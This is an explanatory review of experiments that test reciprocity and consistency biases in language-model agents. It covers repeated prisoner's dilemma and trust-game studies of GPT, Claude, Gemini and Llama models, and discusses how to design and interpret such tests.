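# Reciprocity and Consistency Biases in Language-Model Agents

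## What reciprocity and consistency biases are, and how to look for them in a language model

Reciprocity is the habit of treating others as they have treated you, or as they have treated other people. Consistency is the habit of standing by what you have already said or done. Psychologists and economists have studied both in people for decades. Both are useful because they let strangers trade and friends rely on each other's word. They become biases when someone returns a favour despite having nothing to gain from it, or trusts an old opinion more than the evidence for it warrants.

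Researchers now run similar experiments on language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. A language-model agent is a language model that makes a series of choices or statements, with the earlier ones available to it as text. For example, it may bargain over several messages or play a game over several rounds. Researchers test whether earlier events in the exchange influence the agent's later choices as they influence people's, and whether that influence is stronger than good reasons would justify.

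### Favours, reputations and earlier answers

Direct reciprocity means treating a partner as that partner has treated you. For example, a woman waters her neighbour's plants in August because he watered hers in July, and she might not have done so if he had let hers die.

Indirect reciprocity means helping or refusing someone according to how they have treated others. *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment* (van Apeldoorn and Schram, 2016) tested this on a website where members ask each other for free services. The experimenters sent many requests from profiles that differed only in their record of serving other members. Members granted requests more often when the profile had a history of helping, even though it had never helped the member being asked.

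Consistency bias means giving one's own earlier statement or act more weight than it deserves as evidence. For example, a man tells his family that a drive will take two hours, then hears on the radio that a lane is closed. He sticks to two hours, although he would have said two and a half if he had heard the report first.

### How the past reaches a language model

A favour leaves a trace in a person's brain but normally not in a language model, because the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it responds to a text, stay the same from one turn of a conversation to the next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model with weights *θ* as a function that takes a text *x* and returns a probability distribution *p_θ*(*y* | *x*) over possible continuations *y*, with every call starting from scratch. Any information the model has about the current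 exchange must therefore be in its context, which is all the text it can read when it produces its next output, whoever wrote it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that chatbots appear to remember because the software around the model puts the earlier output back into the next prompt, out of the user's sight.

A repeated game works the same way. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) wrote out the rules of a two-player game, added the record of play so far and a question, and sent the text to two models. After both had chosen, the researchers added the choices and scores to the record and sent the longer text for the next round. The game lasted ten rounds, and in the last one the players' only connection was the written record of the first nine.

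Longer tasks run into the context limit, and the model loses anything that drops out of the context unless another system has kept a copy. Developers could in principle retrain the model on its experiences, but according to *Memento-Skills* (2026), most agents run with frozen weights because of the cost and complexity of retraining. Any adaptation then has to take place in an external memory, which can affect the model only through the context. *Memorix* (2026) describes several routes into the context: a file of rules may take effect only when the agent opens files in a certain folder, a stored skill may appear as a name and short description until the agent fetches the rest, and some systems search a store for fragments that resemble the current task.

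An agent cannot return a favour if the record of it was not retrieved into its context, so a missing reaction may only mean that the retrieval failed. Researchers can also edit an agent's history in a way they cannot edit a human subject's memory. They can change one word from "cooperated" to "defected", or attribute the model's earlier answer to somebody else, and leave everything else the same.

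### When returning a favour is a bias

Suppose an agent cooperates after its partner cooperates and defects after its partner defects. This pattern alone is not evidence of a bias, because a player that cares only about its own score may do the same when there are more rounds to play.

The standard setting is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate. In *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, Reuben and Suetens (2011) gave each player 22 points if both cooperated and 15 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 33 and the other player got 10. Defecting against a cooperator therefore gains 11 points in that round. If the partner defects from then on, it also loses 7 points in every later round in which the two could have kept cooperating. Returning cooperation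 is the better policy with nine such rounds ahead, because defecting would lose 63 points, but with only one round ahead the loss is 7 points and defecting earns more.

A reciprocity bias is the tendency to return a favour or an injury when doing so brings no later gain. Strategic reciprocity is returning a favour in order to gain from it in later rounds. *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity* (Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter, 2014) makes much the same distinction between intrinsic reciprocity, which is a response to past behaviour, and instrumental reciprocity, which is motivated by future gains.

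To separate the two, Reuben and Suetens needed to observe the same person's choices both when the game would continue and when it would end. They recruited 180 people at Tilburg University and put them in fixed pairs, in which one player moved first. After each round, the game had a 60% chance of continuing. In the main version of the experiment, the second mover stated in advance what they would do in four cases, depending on whether the first mover cooperated or defected and whether the game continued or ended. The answers of the 30 people who moved second fell into a few strategies.

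| Second mover's strategy | If the game continues | In the last round | Share of strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional defection | Defects | Defects | 44% |
| Reputation building | Copies the first mover | Defects | 33% |
| Strong reciprocity | Copies the first mover | Copies the first mover | 6% |
| Unconditional cooperation | Cooperates | Cooperates | Under 5% |
| Other | Varies | Varies | 13% |

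Reputation builders and strong reciprocators can be told apart only in the last round, when a good reputation has no further use. Most of the conditional cooperation (cooperating only if the first mover does) was strategic. Reputation building accounted for 64% of it and strong reciprocity for 12%.

The reciprocity index is the rate of cooperation after a partner cooperates minus the rate after the partner defects. Among these second movers, it was 36 points (48% minus 12%) when the game continued and 15 points (21% minus 6%) when it ended. Only the 15 points could count as bias, though this figure is rough because it comes from 30 people. Without the subtraction, an agent that cooperates with everyone in the last round would seem reciprocal when it is only generous.

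The same design details matter when testing models. It helps to have the agent move second, since a player who can't see the other's move in the last round may defect only because it expects the other to. The prompt also has to state that the round is the last, or the model has no reason to treat it that way. Even when the agent knows when the game will end, earlier rounds are not clean evidence, because a selfish player may cooperate in them to build a reputation. Under simplifying assumptions, Reuben and Suetens calculated that doing so benefits a selfish second mover as soon as more than 2.8% of first movers are strong reciprocators. Akata and colleagues point out that a textbook rational player defects throughout a game when it knows the number of rounds, but that argument assumes a partner who reasons the same way. Clean evidence therefore comes only from the final round of a game whose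 length is announced, or from a one-shot game, which has no later rounds.

A "bias" here is not necessarily a mistake, since a person may care about fairness and knowingly give something up for it. For a model, the natural standard is the goal in the prompt. If the instructions are to earn as many points as possible, giving points away in the last round departs from them. If the prompt sets no goal, "bias" means only that the agent returned the favour with no prospect of later gain.

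### When keeping an answer is a bias

Sticking with an earlier answer is often sensible. The evidence for it may still hold, and someone who has forgotten their reasons for a conclusion can reasonably treat the conclusion as a sign that they had some. The same is true of a model whose earlier reasoning is no longer in its context. So we can't call an agent's repetition a bias without a standard for how much weight the earlier answer deserved.

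One standard is Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for how far new evidence should move a belief. *Post-decision biases reveal a self-consistency principle in perceptual inference* (Luu and Stocker, 2018) applied it to human vision. Subjects saw an array of lines, judged whether it tilted clockwise or anticlockwise of a reference direction, and then set a pointer to the exact tilt. An ideal observer who treated these as two separate questions would give estimates that cluster around the true angle. When the tilt was close to the reference, the subjects' estimates instead split into two clusters, shifted towards whichever side they had just named. The estimates fitted a model in which the observer treats the first judgment as fact and rules out every angle that contradicts it. In a further experiment, subjects were told the correct side and assured that it was right, and their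 estimates shifted by about as much as they had after their own fallible guesses. Each experiment had only five subjects, but each subject gave many estimates, and all five in the first experiment showed the pattern.

An earlier choice can also distort how people interpret later evidence. In *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*, people gave later evidence extra weight when it agreed with a choice they had just made. *Inertia and Decision Making* compares people's choices with Bayesian updating, and its subjects tended to repeat earlier choices. When monetary feedback conflicted with the Bayesian answer, they repeated a choice only if they had made it themselves. An experiment on a model should therefore distinguish answers the model produced from answers the researcher wrote in for it.

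Often nobody can calculate the right answer, for instance when the question is how much someone likes a music album. The standard then has to be a matched control, a second set of trials that differs only in the factor under study. Psychologists came to see the need for this after half a century of studies that asked people to rate items, choose between two they had rated equally, and rate them again. The chosen item's rating usually rose and the rejected item's fell, which looked like a choice-supportive bias, in which people become more confident in an option because they have already chosen it.

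But ratings are noisy. Suppose a person rates two albums 7 each but likes the second a little more. She will probably choose the second, and when she rates them again, the scores may well be 6 and 8 even though her taste hasn't changed. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated such people on a computer, holding every preference constant, and still got the classic result. Chen and Risen, two critics of the method, addressed this problem by having some people give both ratings before they chose, so that the choice could not influence either rating. *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* recounts that the gap between the items was about as large in this group, because the choice revealed a preference that was already there.

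A language model's output also usually varies from run to run, so the same mistake is possible here. A fair test compares the model's responses to the same question and evidence with and without its earlier answer in the context.

### Controls, advance plans and the size of an effect

A control condition shows what would have happened anyway. *Cognitive Dissonance*, by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, describes a large replication of a classic experiment on attitude change, in which students wrote essays against their own opinion about tuition fees. Another group received the same information about fees but wrote about something neutral. Without that group, nobody could separate the effect of arguing from the effect of receiving the information.

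The laboratories in that study, which covered 19 countries and almost 5,000 participants, also settled the procedure and analysis before they collected any data. Putting such a plan on record in advance is called preregistration. It matters because someone who tries twenty comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect one to look like a discovery even if there is no real effect. Researchers are probably more tempted to keep trying with language models, since another run costs little and they can reword a prompt until an effect turns up.

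Many studies report the size of an effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation is roughly how far a single result typically falls from its group's average. Suppose a model rates an option at 62 out of 100 on average when its earlier choice is in the context and at 56 when it is not, and the standard deviation is 12 in both conditions. Then *d* is (62 − 56) / 12 = 0.5. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 means that about 69% of the ratings made with the earlier choice in the context are above the average of those made without it, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

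Comparing a model's *d* with a human one can mislead. The standard deviation in a human study reflects how much people differ from each other, but repeated runs of one model on one prompt may differ very little. If the standard deviation in the example were 2 instead of 12, the same six-point difference would give a *d* of 3.

A confidence interval shows how precisely a study has estimated a figure. If a study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true value. With 100 runs in each condition, the six-point difference above has an interval from about 2.7 to 9.3, which excludes zero. With 10 runs in each, the interval widens to roughly −5 to 17, so the data are compatible with no effect or an effect in the opposite direction.

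### One model and one wording

Even a result with a narrow interval may not hold for a different model (a different *θ* in the earlier notation) or a different prompt (a different *x*). Companies train their models on different texts and then use different methods to train them to follow instructions. Akata and colleagues studied GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI has since released newer models, and a figure for one of the older models is at best a guess about its successors.

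Wording matters partly because models' training data includes descriptions of these experiments. A prompt that mentions prisoners, or offers the options "cooperate" and "defect", resembles many textbook passages, and the model may reproduce the textbook answer. Akata and colleagues therefore called the options F and J. They also tested whether their results held when they changed the order of the options, used other letters or numbers as labels, and replaced points with dollars or coins. If a supposed bias disappears after such a change, it was specific to the original prompt.

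Running the same prompt more times only measures the response to that prompt more precisely. Testing ten wordings on five models, with a hundred runs of each combination, is a far better guide to language models in general than running one prompt five thousand times on one model.

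## Returning cooperation and punishing defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma can reveal reciprocity when the same two players play several rounds, because each can respond to the other's earlier choices. Several experiments in this section use the payoffs below, which are the agent's points for one round.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
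| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

In the repeated game, the four payoffs must have the usual ranking, and players must also score less by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) states this second condition formally. Taking turns averages 2.5 points a round here, so the condition holds.

### When it pays to return cooperation

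Suppose the partner cooperates until the agent defects once, and then defects for the rest of the game. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. Suppose also that after every round there is a probability δ of another one. An agent that always cooperates can expect 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … points, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). An agent that defects now gets 5 points at once and 1 point in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Cooperating is at least as good when

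3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. With a 90% chance of another round, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting 14. With a 25% chance, cooperating is worth 4 points and defecting about 5.3.

Tit-for-tat is more forgiving than grim trigger. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move, so it stops punishing soon after the partner starts cooperating again, and a defector loses less. An agent can defect once to gain 2 points, lose 3 points by cooperating in the next round while the partner retaliates, and then carry on as before. Cooperating throughout is better only if 3δ is at least 2, so δ, the chance of another round, has to be at least two thirds. If δ is 60%, a selfish player should therefore cooperate with a grim-trigger partner but defect against a tit-for-tat partner.

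Announcing the last round removes the reason to cooperate in it, because δ is then zero. If both players expect defection in round ten whatever happens earlier, they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either, and the same argument, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Against a tit-for-tat script, which cooperates as long as the agent does, the best plan in a ten-round game is to cooperate nine times and then defect, which earns 32 points. Cooperating in every round earns 30, and defecting in every round earns 14.

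Backward induction is the wrong standard for models that have not been told how long the game will last. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compared models' play with it, although the prompts had given the current round number and never the length of the game. The corrected version drops that comparison. The models had kept cooperating at rates between 0.89 and 0.95 through all 15 rounds, which is sensible for a player who thinks the game will probably continue.

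### Early experiments with GPT and Llama models

Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a scripted player that defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection. The researchers called it unforgiving, and it behaved like a grim-trigger player.

But defecting was also the most profitable response to a partner that would cooperate regardless. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round. It had nothing to retaliate for in the first round, so this looks more like exploitation than a grudge. When they instead added a sentence to the prompt saying that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 began cooperating again in round three.

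Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, tested how much defection Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 would tolerate in games of 100 rounds. The opponent cooperated at random with a fixed probability, which they varied from 0 to 1 across games. They played each game 100 times.

Llama 2 rarely cooperated with opponents that cooperated 40% of the time or less. Its cooperation rose steeply when the opponent's rate reached 60 to 70%, and above 70% its play resembled unconditional cooperation. GPT-3.5's cooperation rose more gradually. It cooperated in 20 to 40% of rounds even with opponents that mostly defected, and it did not cooperate fully even with one that never defected. Llama 3 was the least tolerant of defection. It cooperated close to 100% of the time with an opponent that always cooperated, but less than 30% of the time with any other.

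A random opponent does not respond to the agent's moves, so cooperating never brings a later reward. With the payoffs above, cooperating with an opponent that cooperates 80% of the time earns 2.4 points a round on average, and defecting earns 4.2. Llama 2 gave up points by cooperating in such games, though it was instructed to get as many as possible in the long run. This is better evidence of a reciprocity bias than GPT-4's retaliation, but it is still ambiguous, because a player that doesn't know its opponent is random may reasonably cooperate in the hope of a response.

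Fontana and colleagues also found that the amount of game history shown to the model could distort the result. Against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 was defecting steadily after about five to ten rounds. When it could see the whole history, it then drifted back towards cooperation and cooperated fully after about round 50. When it could see only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. The model probably returned to cooperation because it had trouble with the long prompt, not because it was forgiving.

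### The reciprocity index in 25 models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the widest comparison so far. It covers 25 models from seven developers and 38 games, most of which lasted ten rounds. The prompt contained the rules, the number of rounds and the full history, and labelled the options with neutral letters.

Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played against each other, copies of themselves and scripted opponents. Each pairing had five trials per game. The other nine were frontier models, a developer's most capable ones, and played only the scripted opponents, once each per game. The scripts for the prisoner's dilemma included tit-for-tat, grim trigger, random play, always cooperating and always defecting.

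Affonso calculated the reciprocity index for every model. An invented ten-round game shows how it works, with C for cooperation and D for defection.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | C | C | D | C | C | D | D | C | C | C |
| Agent | C | C | C | D | C | C | D | C | C | D |

The agent has nothing to respond to in round 1, so nine of its choices count. Six came after the partner cooperated (rounds 2, 3, 5, 6, 9 and 10), and the agent cooperated in five of those, or 83%. Three came after the partner defected (rounds 4, 7 and 8), and the agent cooperated in one, or 33%. The index is 83 − 33 = 50 points.

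The index would have been 0 if the agent had cooperated in all ten rounds (100 − 100) or defected in all ten (0 − 0), because it would not have responded to the partner's moves in either case.

The index can also be high for an agent that ignores its partner's moves. For example, an agent might plan from the start to cooperate for five rounds and then defect for five. A tit-for-tat partner copies each move one round later, so the agent is already defecting when the partner starts to defect, and it appears to be retaliating. Its index would be 67 points (four out of six after cooperation, none out of three after defection). Scripted partners that ignore the agent's moves avoid this problem. According to Affonso, the frontier Claude models cooperated 100% of the time with a script that always cooperated in the standard prisoner's dilemma, and far less with one that always defected, so they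 were evidently responding to the partner.

The table gives the results for eight of the 25 models. All figures are percentages except the index, which is in percentage points. The supplement lists last-round rates for only some models.

| Model | Cooperation after cooperation | Cooperation after defection | Index | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 88.3 | 56.9 |
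| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6 | 0.3 | 83.3 | Not listed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 79.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5 | 2.8 | 74.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 70.7 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2 | 18.3 | 48.9 | Not listed |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3 | 22.2 | −7.9 | Not listed |

These figures pool ten "cooperation games", only four of which are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, although the paper's opening figure labels the overall cooperation rates as prisoner's dilemma results. Three more are public goods games, in which four players each decide how many of ten tokens to put into a shared pot. Another is the El Farol bar game, in which players choose whether to visit a bar that is worth visiting only if fewer than 60% of them turn up. It isn't obvious what returning a favour would mean in the bar game, and in the public goods games a contribution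 of five tokens out of ten has to count as either cooperation or defection. A model's score in the prisoner's dilemma alone could therefore be higher or lower than its pooled score.

Affonso also sorts the models into types. A "strict reciprocator" cooperates more than 60% of the time after cooperation and less than 10% after defection. A "grudge-holder" also cooperates more than 60% of the time after cooperation, but less than 3% after defection, so every grudge-holder is also a strict reciprocator. By these definitions GPT-4.1 is a grudge-holder, but Affonso labels it a strict reciprocator in the table of results.

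Little separates the two types. Claude Opus 4.5, a strict reciprocator, cooperated after 7 of 172 defections, and Gemini 3 Pro, a grudge-holder, after 5 of 181. These counts also don't fully support the names. Affonso likens grudge-holders to grim trigger, but a perfect tit-for-tat player never cooperates straight after a defection either. Telling the two strategies apart would require checking whether a model cooperates with a partner that once defected but has gone back to cooperating.

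### Sound play or bias

Good play would produce a high index in most of these games. Against tit-for-tat or grim trigger, an agent that returns cooperation for nine rounds earns far more than one that defects from the start. Refusing to cooperate with a persistent defector also saves points. The two explanations predict different behaviour in the last round.

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of its games in round nine and in none of its 61 games in round ten. GPT-4.1's cooperation rate fell from 47% to 1.5%. Their reciprocity seems to have been strategic, since it almost disappeared when they had nothing left to gain from it. Affonso likewise interprets the pattern as reputation building.

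Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in the last round of 41 of its 72 games (57%). Indiscriminate generosity is an unlikely explanation, because Opus 4.6 cooperated after a defection only eight times across all rounds. At least 33 of the 41 last-round cooperations therefore came after the partner had cooperated. In those games it returned cooperation when no later round could reward it, which is a reciprocity bias as defined earlier. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 had similar last-round rates (56% and 59%). Affonso gives a usual range of 10 to 20% for people in such games.

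Opus 4.6's last-round rate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 68% from 72 games. As before, in some of the games cooperating may not lower a player's own score. In the commons dilemma, for example, everyone gets zero if the players together take too much from a shared resource, so even a selfish player may hold back. The paper's sample prompt also sets no goal, so the model was not disobeying an instruction to maximise its score.

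Affonso suggests that these Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but allows that they may not be inclined to apply backward induction. The second possibility can't explain much about round ten, because backward induction is needed only for earlier rounds. Defecting in the last round only requires the model to recognize that it is the last, and the prompt gives both the round number and the total. The models' written reasons mention fairness and mutual benefit, which fits the first explanation, though those reasons may not be what determined their choices.

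None of these experiments includes a true one-shot game, but Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, came close. They entered models in tournaments with classic strategies such as tit-for-tat, using the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. They instructed each model to maximise its total score and told it the chance that the match would end after each round, which was 10%, 25% or 75%. The corresponding values of δ were 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25, and only the last is below the 0.5 threshold.

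| Chance of another round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 75% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 25% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash almost entirely stopped cooperating past the threshold where a selfish player should defect, while GPT-4o mini cooperated more than before. In one explanation, GPT-4o mini mentioned the 75% chance of the match ending and then proposed to keep cooperating to build trust.

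This cooperation was a mistake, given the goal in the prompt, but most of it was probably not reciprocity. A match with a 75% chance of ending after each round lasts only 1.3 rounds on average, so about three quarters of the moves are opening moves, made before the partner has done anything. GPT-4o mini was mainly cooperating with partners that had not yet moved. It always cooperated after both players had cooperated, and it defected in five of the six cases where it had cooperated and its partner had defected. That looks reciprocal, but the evidence for retaliation is only six cases from one tournament.

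Changing partners between rounds also weakens the strategic motive to cooperate. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with people who had played 100 rounds in an earlier study. The people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round under both conditions. When partners changed, Gemma's cooperation rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%.

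These models were evidently not cooperating for the sake of a continuing relationship. But the experiment is weak evidence about reciprocity, because a model that always cooperates does so regardless of what its partner does. The prompt also described the models as human decision-makers with limited ability to compute optimal strategies, and each model played only one series of 100 rounds per condition.

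### Providers, generations and extended reasoning

In Affonso's study, the four frontier Claude models have reciprocity indices between 80 and 88, and the two versions of the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 score 63 and 64. OpenAI's eight models range from 1 to 71 and Google's six from 6 to 83. Affonso concludes that the provider is a better predictor of cooperation than a model's size, generation or reasoning ability. On the reciprocity index, however, Google's and OpenAI's models vary too widely for the provider to predict a model's score well.

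Differences in opponents could also explain some of the gap between the cheap and expensive models. Haiku played against both scripts and other language models, while the frontier Claude models played only against scripts.

The index rose with each generation of Google's Flash series, from 6 for Gemini 2.0 to 43 for Gemini 2.5 and 83 for Gemini 3. In OpenAI's Mini series, it rose from 49 for GPT-4o Mini to 57 for GPT-4.1 Mini, then fell to 8 for GPT-5 Mini. Overall cooperation in the Mini series fell at both steps, from 50% to 39% to 6%. GPT-4.1 Mini thus cooperated less than GPT-4o Mini but distinguished more sharply between partners that had cooperated and those that had defected.

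Affonso describes OpenAI's overall change as a 33-fold decline, but this compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, a model from a smaller class. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time and has an index of 60, so it would be wrong to conclude that OpenAI's newer models in general have stopped reciprocating.

Two of the models in the study ran both with and without extended reasoning, which lets a model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It made almost no difference to the index. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 63.4 without it and 64.2 with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 42.9 and 43.5. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had a much lower index than its V3 (28 against 46), mainly because R1 cooperated more often after a defection. But R1 and V3 are separate models, so extended reasoning may not be the cause.

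Other experiments suggest that reasoning models pay more attention to incentives, but that this does not always increase cooperation. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) reports that in a game about giving help, most models, and especially reasoning models, cooperated more when future rounds had more weight. *SODE* (2026) found that reasoning models adapted more to their opponent's strategy than models trained only to follow instructions. However, the reasoning models also often worked out the payoffs for a single round and defected, even where continued cooperation would have earned more.

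A model can also misidentify its opponent when it reasons. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), the small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B played 250 games of 30 rounds against five scripted opponents. The model was not told when a game would end and could see only the last ten rounds. The researchers measured, at several points in the model's reasoning, which type of opponent it treated as most likely and how likely it was to defect.

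Against an opponent that always cooperated, the model usually recognised this after a while and began to exploit the opponent. In one game it cooperated for seven rounds, then defected for the remaining 23. Against tit-for-tat, it often concluded that the opponent always defected, and so kept defecting. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model finally misidentified the opponent's strategy, it had identified the strategy correctly earlier in its reasoning and then changed its answer.

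Mistaking a tit-for-tat player for an unconditional defector is understandable after ten rounds of mutual defection, because both would have made the same moves. The model can tell them apart only by cooperating once and seeing how its partner responds, which loses it one point in that round. Continuing to defect would lower the model's rate of cooperation after a defection and could look like a grudge, but the researchers attribute it to a wrong belief about the partner. When the model correctly identified tit-for-tat, it tended to cooperate.

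## Returning money in the trust game

In the prisoner's dilemma both players usually choose at the same time, but in the trust game one player does a favour and the other then decides how much to repay. A sender starts with some money and can pass any part of it to a receiver. The experimenter triples the amount passed, and the receiver decides how much of the tripled sum to send back.

Suppose the sender starts with 10 and sends 6, which becomes 18. If the receiver returns 9, the sender ends with 4 + 9 = 13 and the receiver with 9. If the sender had kept everything, the sender would have ended with 10 and the receiver with 0.

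When two strangers play only once, the receiver gains nothing by returning money, because the sender has already decided and there is no later round in which to reward or punish anyone. The receiver's choice is therefore the closest laboratory version of repaying a favour. A selfish receiver would keep all 18, and a sender who foresaw this would send nothing.

In the human averages Affonso cites, senders pass on about 50% of their money and receivers return about 37% of the tripled amount. A sender breaks even when a third of the tripled amount comes back, so trusting an average receiver, who returns about 5.6 for every 5 sent, is only slightly profitable.

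### What senders expect

The sender in the trust game hasn't received anything yet, so sending money is not a repayment. The sender may expect a return or may only be generous. The dictator game helps to separate these motives, because the sender faces the same choice but the receiver cannot return anything. If a player sends more in the trust game than in the dictator game, it is probably because the player expects a return.

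In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with models from 2023 or earlier, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and several sizes of Llama 2. They had each model play as 53 invented people, each with a name, age, job and background. The model had to state the person's beliefs, desires and intentions before choosing an amount. The sender had $10, and the experimenters tripled the gift in both games.

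GPT-4 sent $6.9 on average in the trust game and $6.3 in the dictator game. People in an earlier study sent $6.0 and $3.6. Smaller models such as Llama2-13b did not send more when a return was possible.

Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 anticipates reciprocity as people do. Both sent more when the recipient could return money, but GPT-4's increase was a quarter of the human one ($0.6 against $2.4) and only just significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.05). When nothing could come back, GPT-4 still sent about 91% as much, compared with 60% for people, so generosity accounts for most of its sending. The tripling may encourage this, since the recipient gets three dollars for each dollar sent.

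*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), a large simulation of human society, also found that senders gave notably more in the trust game than in the dictator game. In the investment games of *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025), models sent each other a larger share of their money when the stakes were lower and when they did not share a context.

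The goal in the prompt can matter even more. Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025), in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, had models send money for ten rounds to a program that returned a fixed 0%, 50% or 100% of what it received. They told the models how many rounds were left and the average amount returned so far. With the 50% program, sending everything earns $150 in total and sending nothing earns $100, or 67% of the maximum. With the 100% program, sending everything earns $300 and sending nothing still earns $100, or 33% of the maximum.

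When Li and colleagues told OpenAI's o1-mini to maximise its profit, it earned exactly 67% and 33% of the maximum, which is what a player who never sends anything would earn. The reasoning model o3-mini earned 67% and 40%. DeepSeek-R1 earned 90% and 75%, because it sent small amounts at first and sent more if money came back. A sender who starts at zero and stays there can't find out whether the receiver would return money. In one explanation, o1-mini described the ten-round game as one-shot and reasoned that the receiver would keep everything.

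The same two OpenAI models sent money readily when the prompt told them to be helpful. With that prompt, o3-mini earned 98% of the maximum with the 50% program and 96% with the 100% program. Sending little is therefore weak evidence that a model has a fixed disposition to distrust others.

Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, measured 20 models' expectations directly between November 2025 and January 2026. They showed each model how much five receivers had been given and had returned, then asked what share the next receiver would return. A program used the answer to generate five new examples, with some random variation, and asked again. After up to 30 repetitions, the influence of the original examples had faded and the answers reflected the model's general expectations.

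Human receivers return 37.2% on average, and GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to this. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower returns. The answers from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B fell into two clusters, as if there were two kinds of receiver. The prompt told each model to imagine being a researcher and predict what somebody else would do. Yan and colleagues call the results the models' "trustworthiness priors", but a model could predict that people return very little and still return half itself.

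A sender's expectations also change with the receiver's record. *Social Priors* (2026), which studies how descriptions of AI users affect models' trust, compared prosocial and antisocial versions of models. When the receiver was an unfamiliar person with no record, the prosocial versions expected more money back and sent more. After three exchanges in which the other player had exploited the sender, both versions sent nothing.

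A sender who expects no return saves money by keeping it, so keeping it may not be punishment. After ten exploitative exchanges, the prosocial versions sent $4.3 out of $10, which is harder to explain because a longer record of exploitation is a stronger reason to send nothing. Llama 2 likewise went back to cooperating with a constant defector when it could see a long history, so the length of the record may be part of the cause.

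### What receivers give back

Many experiments do not test how a model behaves as the receiver. Li and colleagues used a program as the receiver, and so did *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025), in which a model with an assigned persona plays the sender. When a model does play the receiver, its average return is not enough to show reciprocity, because a receiver that returns 40% however much the sender risked may simply be generous. The change in the share returned as the amount received varies is a more useful measure, roughly equivalent to the reciprocity index for the prisoner's dilemma.

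Even a rising share has an alternative explanation. Suppose a receiver only wants both players to end with the same amount. If the sender starts with 10 and the receiver with nothing, a sender who passes on *x* has 10 − *x* left and the receiver has 3*x*. Returning 2*x* − 5 makes them equal. If both players start with 10, as they do in some versions of the game, the receiver has to return 2*x* to make them equal.

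| Amount sent | Amount received | Equalising return, only the sender starts with 10 | Equalising return, both start with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 3 (25%) | 8 (67%) |
| 6 | 18 | 7 (39%) | 12 (67%) |
| 8 | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |
| 10 | 30 | 15 (50%) | 20 (67%) |

In the first version, a receiver who dislikes inequality will appear to reward trust even if it doesn't care about the sender's trust. In the second, returning two thirds equalises the payoffs whatever the sender sends, so a returned share that rises with the amount sent is better evidence of reciprocity.

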